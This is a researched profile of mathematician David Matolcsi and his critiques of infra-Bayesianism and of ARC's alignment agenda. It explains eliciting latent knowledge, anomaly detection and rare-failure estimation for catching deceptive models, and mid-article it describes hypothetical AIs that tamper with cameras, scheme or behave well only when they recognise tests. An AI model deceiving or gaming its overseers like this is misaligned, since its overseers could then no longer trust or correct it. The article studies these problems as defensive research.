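# David Matolcsi: from mathematics to alignment theory and AI regulation

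## Mathematics, a research fellowship and the move into AI alignment

David (Dávid) Matolcsi is a Hungarian mathematician who moved into AI alignment research and then into AI regulation. The name appears in the results of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2018 and 2019, and on two combinatorics papers in 2020. Matolcsi also mentions some earlier mathematical research and a finance internship in *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*. Over the winter of 2022–23, Matolcsi was a fellow at SERI MATS (now called MATS), a mentored research programme for people entering AI alignment. From October 2023 to January 2025, Matolcsi did theory work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Matolcsi then joined the European AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose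 AI models. In a disclaimer at the top of *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post about an AI mathematics benchmark, Matolcsi confirms working for the AI Office and writing in a personal capacity.

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, even when the systems are too capable for people to check their work directly. It attracts mathematicians because some alignment researchers hope to prove things about such systems in advance, by precisely defining an ideal learner or an ideal explanation and working out what follows.

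### Olympiads and sumsets

Little of Matolcsi's training in Hungary is documented. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2018 lists a Dávid Matolcsi in the Hungarian team with 21 points out of 42, a bronze medal and 193rd place. The 2019 distribution lists the same name with 25 points, a silver medal and 132nd place. There is no record of which university Matolcsi attended afterwards, or for what degree.

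The 2020 papers don't fill that gap. Matolcsi, Ruzsa and colleagues (2020), in *An Analytic Approach to Cardinalities of Sumsets*, give addresses at the Alfréd Rényi Institute in Budapest or at Oxford for the three other authors, and no institution at all for Matolcsi. That this coauthor is the later alignment researcher is an inference, though a fairly safe one, from the name, the Hungarian setting and the researcher's own mention of past mathematical work. (The acknowledgements thank Máté Matolcsi, a different mathematician, whose many papers are no part of this career.)

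The subject of the paper takes little background. The sumset A+B of two finite sets of integers, or of integer vectors, consists of every sum a+b with a from A and b from B. Some sets produce few coincidences among these sums: {0,1,2}+{0,10} has six elements, the most possible. Others produce many, and {0,1,2}+{0,1} has only four. Matolcsi and the other authors wanted to know which structures force a sumset to be large whatever one adds to them. Their answer covers the corners of a cube. If U is any set of points in {0,1}^d, the vectors of length d whose entries are all 0 or 1, then for all finite nonempty sets A and B of integer vectors of that length

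|A+B+U| ≥ |U|·√(|A||B|),

where the bars count elements. Nobody can improve the factor |U|, since with single points for A and B both sides equal |U|.

In one dimension, proving the bound takes little more than school algebra. Let U = {0,1}, let A be the whole numbers from 0 to m−1, and let B be those from 0 to n−1. Then A+B runs from 0 to m+n−2, and adding U extends it by one, so A+B+U has exactly m+n elements. This is at least the theorem's bound of 2√(mn), because m+n−2√(mn) is the square of √m−√n. For m = 9 and n = 4, the count is 13 and the bound is 12; the two are equal when m = n. If A or B has gaps, A+B+U still has at least m+n elements, because a sumset X+Y of integers always has at least |X|+|Y|−1.

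*A Weighted Prékopa-Leindler Inequality and Sumsets with Quasicubes* (Green, Matolcsi and colleagues, 2020) uses a slicing argument to extend the bound to higher dimensions. The argument cuts every set into layers by the last coordinate. U has at most two layers, U₀ and U₁, and each lies in a cube of one dimension less. The layer of A+B+U at height n contains Aₓ+Bᵧ+U₀ whenever x+y = n, and Aₓ+Bᵧ+U₁ whenever x+y = n−1. If the bound holds one dimension down, it applies to each of these pieces. The layer at height n therefore has at least as many points as the largest value of |U₀|·√(|Aₓ||Bᵧ|) with x+y = n or |U₁|·√(|Aₓ||Bᵧ|) with x+y = n−1. Summing over all n reduces the problem to one about two sequences of numbers, √|Aₓ| and √|Bᵧ|.

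The hard case is when U₀ and U₁ differ in size. András Prékopa had settled the case of equal sizes in 1971. For a ratio δ = |U₁|/|U₀| below 1, Matolcsi and colleagues show that the worst sequences are increasingly long geometric progressions 1, δ, δ², …. The progressions' contribution to the layers, in units of |U₀|, approaches 1+δ+δ²+… = 1/(1−δ), while the quantity it is compared with approaches 1/(1−δ²). The quotient of these limits is 1+δ, and multiplying it by |U₀| gives |U|, as the induction requires.

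Ben Green and Terence Tao had already proved much of this for ordinary cubes, using geometric methods. The slicing proof also covers "quasicubes", where those methods do not carry over. The two layers of a quasicube need not be copies of each other, as with the four points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2). It also matters that the proof adds three sets rather than two. For sums A+B in which both sets contain the cube, the paper does not determine the smallest possible ratio |A+B|/√(|A||B|), even for {0,1}^d itself, and shows only that it lies between 2^(d/2) and (3/2)^d. With three sets, the corresponding minimum for a product is the product of the minimums, so induction works. It follows that the sum of 2^k−1 copies of a subset V of a quasicube has at least |V|^k elements. The full cube {0,1}^d meets this bound exactly for k = 2, since three copies sum to {0,1,2,3}^d, which has 4^d = (2^d)^2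 elements.

### Learning in a world outside the hypotheses

The fellowship at SERI MATS lasted three and a half months and was nearly over at the end of February 2023. The mentor was Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme was about as mathematical as alignment work gets. Matolcsi applied because it looked like the nearest fit for someone with a pure mathematics background, but soon came to think this was a poor way to choose a research topic. Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that know only some laws of their environment and prepare for the worst case those laws allow. Kosoy discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a change to Bayesian decision theory for agents whose true environment may not be among those they can consider.

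Matolcsi's technical post from the fellowship, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, examines what the theory can prove. It uses theorems from Kosoy and the standard literature, and adds Matolcsi's own examples to test the limits of infra-Bayesian learning.

In the classical setting, an agent takes an action each turn, receives an observation and incurs some loss. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history. The *regret* of a policy in an environment is its expected loss there minus the expected loss of the best policy for that environment. The agent has a hypothesis class, which is the list of environments it considers possible, and it learns the class if its average regret goes to zero in every environment in the class as its lifetime grows. There are classes that no agent can learn. Suppose that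 in one environment the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven or hell, and that another environment swaps which action leads where. No policy does well in both. Neither classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good answer to such traps, and Matolcsi leaves them out.

An environment that is not on the list is *non-realizable*. Real agents are normally in this situation, because the world contains the agent and is therefore too large for the agent to model fully. There is also a logical obstacle, since an agent with a perfect model of itself could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of what the model predicts.

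Matolcsi's first counterexample shows that an agent can do well across a broad class of environments and still do badly outside it. The agent has two actions, one with no penalty and one with a penalty of 1 each time. It considers only "bandit" environments, in which the chances of each observation depend only on the current action, as with a row of slot machines. Its policy is to play the penalized action as long as the observations alternate perfectly (0, 1, 0, 1), then switch permanently to the other action after the first break. In a bandit environment, perfect alternation soon ends. With fair coin flips, the policy wastes two turns on average, which is negligible over a long run, so its regret over the whole class is close to zero. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the penalty on every turn.

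Matolcsi admits that the example is contrived, since it is hard to see why training would produce that particular flaw. But the aim was a provable guarantee, and the example shows that low regret inside the class doesn't provide one.

A bigger class of hypotheses does not remove the flaw either. The class of hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, where the agent can always get back to earlier states, includes a world that alternates, so a learner of this class must handle alternation. But the flaw can move to another sequence. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). One such sequence has observations that are 1 at square-free positions and 0 at all others. Every finite-state hypothesis assigns this sequence a vanishing probability, so a policy may misbehave on it with almost no increase in regret. The problem is serious because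 the sequence follows a rule and a real environment could produce it, whereas a flaw triggered by one random string would hardly ever matter.

### What a partial law buys

In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a law rather than a complete environment. A law only restricts the probabilities of what comes next to some range (formally, a closed convex set of distributions). The agent assumes that an adversary, conventionally called Murphy, knows its policy and picks the probabilities within that range that maximize the agent's loss. Regret is then the policy's worst-case loss under the law minus the smallest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve.

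The square-free sequence is still too complicated for a finite-state law to describe in full, but a law can easily describe part of it by requiring every fourth and every ninth observation to be 0 and letting Murphy choose the rest. That leaves 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 of positions free, about 0.667, while the share of numbers that are square-free is 6/π², about 0.608. The difference comes from positions such as 25 and 49, which the law leaves free although a square divides them.

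To see why the closeness matters, put prices on things. Say an observation of 1 costs the agent 3, an observation of 0 costs nothing, and the foolish action costs 1 as before. The agent has the flaw: it plays the foolish action as long as it sees the square-free sequence. Murphy can either send as many 1s as the law permits or send the square-free sequence and set off the flaw. The agent's average loss per turn is then:

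| What the law requires | Murphy sends every 1 permitted | Murphy sends the square-free sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 | 2.82 |
| Every fourth and ninth observation is 0 | 2.00 | 2.82 |

With no constraint, Murphy gains nothing by triggering the flaw, because doing so means giving up too many 1s. The flaw therefore doesn't make the worst case any worse, and regret bounds cannot exclude it. Under the partial law, Murphy gives up only about 6% of positions and gains a full unit every turn. The flaw now adds about 0.82 per turn to regret, so an agent that has learned this law cannot have it. This rough law is simple enough for the agent to represent, so it protects the agent even in a world the agent could never describe completely. A classical learner with finite-state hypotheses gets no such protection.

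According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the main hope of the approach is that a modest number of laws might approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet, and do so closely enough to rule out such flaws. Matolcsi asks what "likely to meet" means but has no answer.

Some tricks may also catch both kinds of agent. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise that a long reward will follow if the agent keeps playing the costly action until some later turn. The promise is false, and a new one follows it. If an agent's starting beliefs favour worlds where such messages are true, and give Morse code almost no chance otherwise, it can keep falling for this through a sizeable fraction of its life, even if it follows the Bayes-optimal policy, the best one available given those beliefs. More natural starting beliefs might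 help. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that favours short programs, eventually learns that every even-numbered bit is 1, whatever the odd bits do. Matolcsi reports that the question is still open when the even bits are 1 only with some fixed probability. The need for a hard theorem to prove something this simple was part of the motivation for infra-Bayesianism.

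### The hot stove

The first row of the table shows the basis of Matolcsi's main objection. An agent with no suitable law sees a square-free world go well in 39% of turns and can't explain why. Murphy would never allow that many good turns just to trick the agent, so the worst-case reasoning doesn't cover the situation and the guarantee no longer holds.

Matolcsi illustrates this with a story about an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, which both fit a world run by a malevolent power. When the rain stops, the agent takes this for bait and still avoids the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. Sunshine and a coin together are worth more than an unburnt hand, so this can't be a trick, and the agent, with no plan for such luck, may as well touch the stove. Matolcsi calls the story somewhat unfair, since an agent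 whose laws account for most of the good events avoids this problem. It is unclear which set of laws would do that in general.

A reply beneath the post, apparently from Kosoy, called this a misreading, saying that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, and that people who played with chemicals once looked foolish too. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story has finished exploring the stove, and that what it learned should still apply whatever the weather. The next reply agreed that a bound on regret does not formally imply leaving the stove alone, but maintained that any natural algorithm with such a bound would do so. It proposed a stricter requirement to close the gap, which a further comment withdrew as inconsistent. That comment tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses can never be sure the stove always burns, and so may have to keep testing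 it. This may be right about ideal agents, but Matolcsi's objection still stands as a claim about what anyone has proved.

An obvious repair is to add laws that the stove burns and that every other action causes at most some fixed average loss. Matolcsi asks what period the average should cover. If it covers a fixed number of turns, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will break the law. If it covers the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on how long the agent lives, and learning stops making sense. For example, the agent could test a law that the stove burns for half a lifetime and then turns things to gold only by touching the stove for half its life.

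The post describes the general guarantees as "pretty weak" but "at least some improvement" on a theory that needs its hypotheses to include the full environment, and the square-free example supports both judgments.

### Doubts about the whole programme

Matolcsi's less technical companion review, dated 28 February 2023, went further, advising most people considering the same fellowship to work on the underlying problems in their own way before learning the formalism. After three months of reading, he had found many definitions and conjectures but very few theorems that separate an infra-Bayesian agent from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's older model of an ideal agent. He did credit the theory with handling Newcomb-like problems, in which another party has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. In the discussion that followed, Kosoy said this matters because a classical learner can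 fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it under a fairly broad condition.

Matolcsi was most critical of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which an agent values the computations that the universe runs. The mathematics doesn't allow any computation to have a negative value, so an agent built this way would accept the creation of a hell in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy regarded this as a serious problem, but suggested that in a finite universe a hell would at least take up room that a heaven could use. This did not reassure Matolcsi, because the agent might still run labour camps now to fill more of the universe with happiness later. Matolcsi liked the questions behind the framework but considered it a failure.

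Work on the theory continued. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which opens the original exposition, now carries a note advising newcomers to start elsewhere because its notation is obsolete. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* is a newer introduction that begins with non-realizable environments.

Matolcsi also had a deeper doubt that such progress would not resolve. Studying ideal agents is supposed to help because real agents approximate them, much as a chess master approximates perfect play. In the review, Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be close enough to any ideal for this to help, and compares them to Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw evidence. A better theory of optimisation would not have helped the British generals predict him, or helped his schoolteacher raise him differently. Matolcsi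 did favour a better mathematical understanding of deep learning itself, but doubted that it would lead back to Kosoy's ideal agents, and planned to look into other approaches first. Matolcsi started the job at ARC that October.

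## Theory work at the Alignment Research Center, 2023 to 2025

At ARC, Matolcsi joined the work on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has misled its sensors or its overseers. ARC had laid out the problem in its first technical report, in December 2021. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that its owners can see only through cameras, and they train it to act so that the cameras show the diamond still in place. The AI can do this by keeping thieves out, or by letting the diamond go and tampering with the cameras, and the owners would see the same thing on screen. To plan either course, the AI has to predict what will happen in the vault, so it probably contains the information that its owners lack.

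ARC also wanted to protect against deceptive alignment, in which an AI with its own aims behaves well during training and waits for a chance to do harm. It hoped to handle both problems with *heuristic explanations*, which are formal but unproved arguments for why a mathematical object, such as a neural network, behaves as it does.

### The plan

In outline, the plan went like this:

1. A developer trains a model in the usual way.
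2. While training runs, a second process searches for a heuristic explanation of what the model does. A loss function scores each candidate, and the search keeps adjusting the explanation to improve its score.
3. Another program uses the explanation for *low probability estimation* (LPE), which means estimating how often a model would produce an output too rare to find by sampling, or for *mechanistic anomaly detection* (MAD), which means flagging cases in which a model's usual behaviour arises for an unusual internal reason.
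4. The developer uses these estimates or flags to catch camera tampering and deception.

The explanation might be as large as the model, and no human would need to understand it. Jacob Hilton's October 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, compares this approach to formal verification, in which software proves things about other software. ARC thought proof was too strict a standard for neural networks and wanted a looser kind of explanation that a machine could still find and use.

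ARC also wanted the search to take only a small percentage of the compute used for training. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason to think this is possible. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of its behaviour needs no more parameters than that, a random search should find the explanation about as quickly as it would find the model. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers use in practice, is harder to analyse, but ARC hoped a similar argument would hold.

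ARC itself gave a counterexample. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by rules that fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in it may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation longer than the rules. ARC answered that such a pattern can matter only if it often turns up by chance, so a search that runs as long as the simulation should also find it. ARC called this answer plausible, but also said the plan was most likely to fail at the search for explanations.

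Most of a language model's training goes into predicting the next word of ordinary text, so the search for an explanation would have to begin during that stage, with one general enough to be adapted later to diamonds or anything else. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, the plan might not help a company that would only refine an existing model, not train a new one from scratch.

### The no-coincidence principle

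All of this assumes that an explanation exists. ARC's *no-coincidence principle* is the conjecture that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement. A neural network is a mathematical object, so the principle also covers claims about how often it answers correctly on a precisely defined set of inputs.

The standard example is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. It was unproven while Matolcsi was at ARC, but mathematicians had long had a convincing reason to believe it. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), or about one in 14 near a million. If n and n+2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for all n below one million gives about 6,247 expected pairs, compared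 with an actual count of 8,169.

The estimate falls short because it treats n and n+2 as unrelated. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n+2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 in 4/9 of cases, but for n and n+2 this is true in only 1/3, so the estimate shrinks by a factor of 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, for 7 it is 35/36, and all the primes together multiply the estimate by about 1.32. The prediction becomes 8,248 pairs, within 1% of the actual count. It also grows without limit as the range of numbers grows, which is why mathematicians expect infinitely many pairs. The argument is not a proof, because it doesn't rule out some unknown pattern among the primes, but it explains the statement in a few lines.

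ARC wanted a formal language in which a computer could write and check arguments of this kind. Its first attempt was the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Mark Xu of ARC discussed on AXRP in July 2023, a few months before Matolcsi arrived. In the twin primes example, assuming independence is easy but gives an answer about 24% too low. Such a language would also have to handle the harder step of identifying which dependence to correct for.

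Matolcsi found the prospect of creating a formal language for heuristic arguments frightening. Mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time without one, and creating it would be a revolution in mathematics. ARC's attempts had not gone far, and by the time Matolcsi left, the group had made this part of the work a low priority. He also thought the principle itself was dubious, though somewhat plausible. The group tested it on famous theorems and conjectures and usually found a short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture was an exception. It is the conjecture that, for every size divisible by four, a square grid can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason for it. This more or less committed ARC to the view that the conjecture was false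 or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed.

### Two uses for an explanation

LPE deals with failures too rare to show up in testing. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) describes a tester who can run a model only 10,000 times. If all 10,000 runs go well, the true rate of catastrophe could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and the tester cannot find out which by thinking more about the same runs.

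ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which lists Matolcsi among the people who did the research, describes a way around this. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of the model to be active at once, and each is active in one case out of a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, and researchers can calculate it without observing a catastrophe. The estimate should be higher for a deceptive model. However good the model is at recognising tests, it will sometimes mistake a test for real use, and the small chance that it then attacks deliberately is far greater than the chance that a harmless model causes a catastrophe by accident.

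The simplest version of the method tracks the range of possible internal states through the network one layer at a time, and ARC considered this fundamentally flawed. For example, a network might compute some complicated yes-or-no property of its input, compute it again in the next layer, and output 1 if the results match. The results always match, but a method that no longer tracks how the first was computed treats them as independent coin flips and predicts a match half the time. ARC's early experiments were not encouraging either, since its methods did no better than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause trouble and then corrects for the oversampling.

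In the diamond example, a developer using MAD collects many cases in which nobody could have tampered with the cameras, and uses the search to explain why the cameras show a diamond. In every case, the explanation includes a real diamond in the vault. Later, when the AI is at work, a program compares each new case with that explanation. If the cameras show a diamond because the AI has fed them a false picture, the explanation no longer fits, and the program raises an alarm. MAD is attractive because the developer needs no examples of tampering, which are hard to get when the tamperer is cleverer than the people watching.

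### Assuming a detector

In most of its theoretical work during Matolcsi's last half-year there, ARC assumed that someone already had a *catastrophe detector*, a program that reliably judges whether a proposed action would be catastrophic but is too slow to run on every action. With a fast detector, a developer could simply block the catastrophic actions. A weaker but trusted AI might serve as the slow detector if it had plenty of time to study each action, question the stronger model about it and run its own experiments. ARC admitted that it did not know how to build a detector with the properties it needed, but it hoped to learn something by assuming one existed and to drop the assumption later.

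The assumption was supposed to help with *capacity allocation*, which means deciding which parts of a model's behaviour to explain with limited capacity. A large model does many things, and most of them have nothing to do with deception. But if researchers join the detector to the end of the model, they get a single network whose only output is "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", and they only have to explain why the output is almost never "catastrophe". Tracing back from that output should lead to the parts of the model that matter.

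Nobody had a method for the tracing. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows the difficulty with a simpler case, which ARC called safe distillation. A slow, trusted model solves some task, and a fast, untrusted model has learned to give the same answers. The aim is to notice when the fast model's answers differ, without running the slow one. For example, the slow model could be a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, and the fast one a neural network that plays very well. Explaining why they often choose the same move would require finding parts of the network that correspond to parts of the exhaustive search, and Matolcsi could not imagine what those would be.

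Real AI systems would be less mismatched, but ARC planned for the worst case, so an extreme example counts. Matolcsi thought the more realistic cases were hopeless too. A model that answers at once and a model that reasons at length in words share few steps, and if either can search the web, the reason they agree depends partly on what is on the web. The detector made clear what counted as a catastrophe but did not help researchers decide which parts of the model to explain.

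### The second-largest number

ARC's experiments used a much smaller task, in which a network receives a list of random numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. This let ARC put off the question of *empirical regularities*, facts that a model learned from its data and that have no further explanation inside the model. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training text did. With lists of random numbers, everything about the network's success can in principle be explained.

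ARC's *AlgZoo*, which came out after Matolcsi had left, names him among the people behind this work. It doesn't give his share, though it credits Zihao Chen with training and first analysing the largest of the three networks that it examines in detail:

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
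| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy from its parameters, without running it on examples. The smallest network multiplies its two inputs by two weights and compares the results. The weights depend on which of six regions the pair of inputs falls in. They guarantee the right answer in four regions. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network errs only when the inputs are almost identical. A simple geometric calculation shows that about one pair in 13,000 is this close, which matches the measured error rate. Establishing that rate by testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

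ARC also scores explanations with surprise accounting, which counts, in bits, how much an explanation leaves to luck. Here the signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, checking the four safe regions for 4, and the near-equality in the other two for 22. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the amount of selection that training put into it, and the total here, 40 bits, plausibly meets that standard. Going region by region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

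The 432-parameter network keeps 16 internal values and updates them each time it reads a number. ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One holds the largest number read before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. After the network has read 3 and 9, these values are about 3 and 6; once it has also read 7, they are about 9 and 0. The other three record similar maxima, some with one earlier number left out. These maxima are useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 internal values that is right 99% of the time.

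Most of the trained network's other 11 values are too entangled to analyze this way. ARC could not use what it understood to estimate the network's accuracy as well as running it on examples does, and wrote that doing so would be a major breakthrough. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as this network.

Matolcsi compared ARC's theory work to building a bridge across the Atlantic. One team was studying tiny networks, which he likened to laying bricks in Liverpool. Another was working out what to do with explanations that nobody yet knew how to write, which he likened to laying the road in New York. Others at ARC were less pessimistic about the gap between the two.

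### Staying and leaving

Soon after joining, Matolcsi noticed that ARC had never written down many of its central questions, so even job applicants knew little about its plan. He volunteered to write up the plan, and ARC gladly agreed. But his descriptions never quite satisfied Christiano and Xu, who understood it best, and he kept putting off the drafts until he could follow their thinking better. He later apologised, saying this was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its agenda. Three posts appeared in 2025, after he had left. They were mostly objections, and ARC announced them on its own blog.

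In the first of these posts, Matolcsi wrote that he had become very sceptical by the time he left. He soon corrected this in *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, writing that he had been very sceptical from the beginning, for largely the same reasons. At first he told himself that either ARC would convince him, or he would show that the plan could not work and free some clever people to do something else. He still thinks this was somewhat reasonable, if partly an excuse. Within half a year, though, his arguments with Christiano and Xu had become repetitive, and neither side could persuade the other. Eight months in, two friends visited him in California and noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He believes he should have quit then, but he stayed another seven months, 15 in total.

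He attributes this to cowardice. He was bad at coding, thought of mathematics as his main skill, and saw few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety, none of which looked better than ARC. Spending his afternoons reading widely about other kinds of safety research changed his mind, as he came to feel he had more to offer than mathematics. He then applied elsewhere and got offers.

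Matolcsi called ARC "a very good workplace" where his colleagues were kind and took his doubts seriously, and said he enjoyed the job apart from the guilt of thinking it useless. As he understood it, the people who stayed usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero. He did not call them cowards, since with so much at stake, odds of 10–20% would justify the work.

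Matolcsi had written that either ARC's plan was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of its basics. A colleague from ARC disputed this in the comments, saying that any misunderstanding concerned finer details, several layers deep in the argument, but took no position on whether the objections were fatal. Matolcsi answered that friends who knew nothing about ARC reached the same objections within minutes. When he told them that ARC wanted to estimate the probability of rare outputs only "as well as the model knows" it, they asked what that meant, and he had no answer. Christiano and Xu had answers that convinced him while he was in the room, but he could never reproduce them afterwards. He could not tell whether he was failing to follow sound reasoning or listening to people who had deluded themselves and were better at arguing than he was.

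The exchange doesn't settle who was right about the plan. But Matolcsi was a capable mathematician who spent most of his time at ARC asking these questions of the two people who knew the plan best, and he still couldn't restate their answers. This suggests that, in early 2025, the plan was far from a form that outsiders could check.

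## The published case against ARC's plan, and ARC's answers

Matolcsi titled the three posts of 2025 *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The first is about finding explanations, and the other two are about how ARC wanted to use them. Two people from ARC, apparently Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton, replied in the comments. A longer reply came in 2026, apparently from Christiano, who had left ARC and since returned as its executive director. By then ARC had changed its plan, including several parts that Matolcsi considered weakest.

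### What counts as a brute fact

Matolcsi worried most about empirical regularities. An explanation of a language model has to take some facts about the data as given, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". But someone could also take it as given that a model behaves nicely whenever testers ask it to, and then the explanation would never expose a model that is scheming. Matolcsi saw no principled place to draw the line, and noticed that ARC kept putting off its hardest questions until it had solved this one.

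Hilton, if he wrote the reply, defended a narrower goal. He argued that ARC might produce a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks, and that this would probably be useful for something even if the plans for LPE and MAD changed. Matolcsi asked for one valuable use that would not run into empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that any realistic use would run into them, since developers train every model worth worrying about on real data. He still thought it easier to work out formal explanations first. Another commenter suggested keeping everything formal by having a second network generate the inputs, but someone would then have to explain that network, which also learned from real data.

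According to the 2026 reply, ARC doesn't need a line, because it can prefer simpler facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learner would adopt it as a fact about the world. ARC wants to collect many simple facts and derive the model's behaviour from them.

Christiano also dropped an assumption that had made the problem worse. In 2025, ARC expected to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. If a queen's value needs no explanation, it is hard to say why a model's honesty would need one. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to allow brute facts only about data from an unknown source. For a chess model with a known opponent, it should be possible to calculate how much losing the queen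 hurts the model's chances, and more accurately than by playing out many games. This claim is far more ambitious than the old one, but much easier to test.

### Apples and the Moon

The next objection concerns capacity allocation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory connecting them. By ordinary standards, the best explanation would derive both facts from gravity. A search that favors such explanations could use all its capacity rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before it reached anything about deception. Restricting the search to the model's own thinking would not help much. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate the model's thinking from its picture of the world, and he expected AI psychology to be as full of unexplained facts as human psychology.

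Xu apparently answered that gradient descent already makes these trade-offs. As training lowers the loss, a network learns to memorise "Obama" but to find a common rule for falling apples and falling pears, without anyone specifying either. A good loss function for explanations would only have to take as given what training took as given. A model that deceives on purpose does so for reasons, so its deception would not be taken as given.

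Matolcsi still didn't see how this would work. Training, he argued, allocates capacity to whatever improves performance. The search for explanations would have to account for scheming, which makes no difference to performance in training, while ignoring everything else that makes no difference. I think this is a good answer to the analogy, which shows that a search can allocate capacity but not that it will do so in the way safety requires.

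The 2026 reply tries to avoid the choice. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC had set a more definite target: to estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Christiano writes the estimator as G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, such as how often a network gives a wrong answer, π is the explanation, and m is the computing budget. The older version, G(X|π), had no budget, so the explanation had to supply everything the estimator needed.

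An example from *Competing with sampling* shows the separate roles of π and m. A circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs and 0 on the rest, though a rough look at its structure suggests an even split. Sampling can detect the gap after about 10,000 runs. Suppose that only the first ten bits affect the output. The explanation π records that the other 90 are irrelevant. If there is no reason behind the 49%, the estimator uses its budget to run all 1,024 combinations of the first ten bits, and gets the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs to detect the gap.

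ARC also forbids the estimator to extrapolate from checked cases to unchecked ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, π implies an average output of 0, and the first 100 inputs all give 1. Someone taking a sample would guess an average of 1. ARC's estimator must output 100/1,024, or about 0.1, unless π contains a reason why the rest should be the same. The rule matters for alignment because a deceptive model's behaviour in tests is a bad guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

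An explanation could just contain the answer, so ARC requires a single explanation, π, to work for many randomly chosen questions. For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes for a π of about a trillion parameters. A very specific question that takes n bits to specify may need another n bits of advice.

This removes the capacity allocation problem in its old form. Nobody has to decide which unimportant details to include in π, because the estimator handles them by computing. The apples and the Moon are harder to answer, since both are facts about the world. Christiano accepts that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model, so that part of the objection now applies at a different stage of the plan. He would like those facts to be roughly the ones the AI has learned.

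Finding π for a trained network is as hard as ever. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a staff member giving a personal view wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC also still needs to watch training as it happens, because cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a finished program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. A company that only refines an old model would therefore still be a problem for ARC's plan. ARC once hoped to use a small percentage of the training compute on explanations, but *Competing with sampling* describes doubling the compute as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

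### Facts outside the model

An AI's success depends partly on things outside it. If it uses a Python interpreter, for example, an explanation of its accuracy has to cover why the interpreter works. ARC answered in 2025 that the explanation only had to contain as much information as the model does. Matolcsi objected that this would explain why the AI believes it will succeed, whereas ARC wanted to explain why it does succeed.

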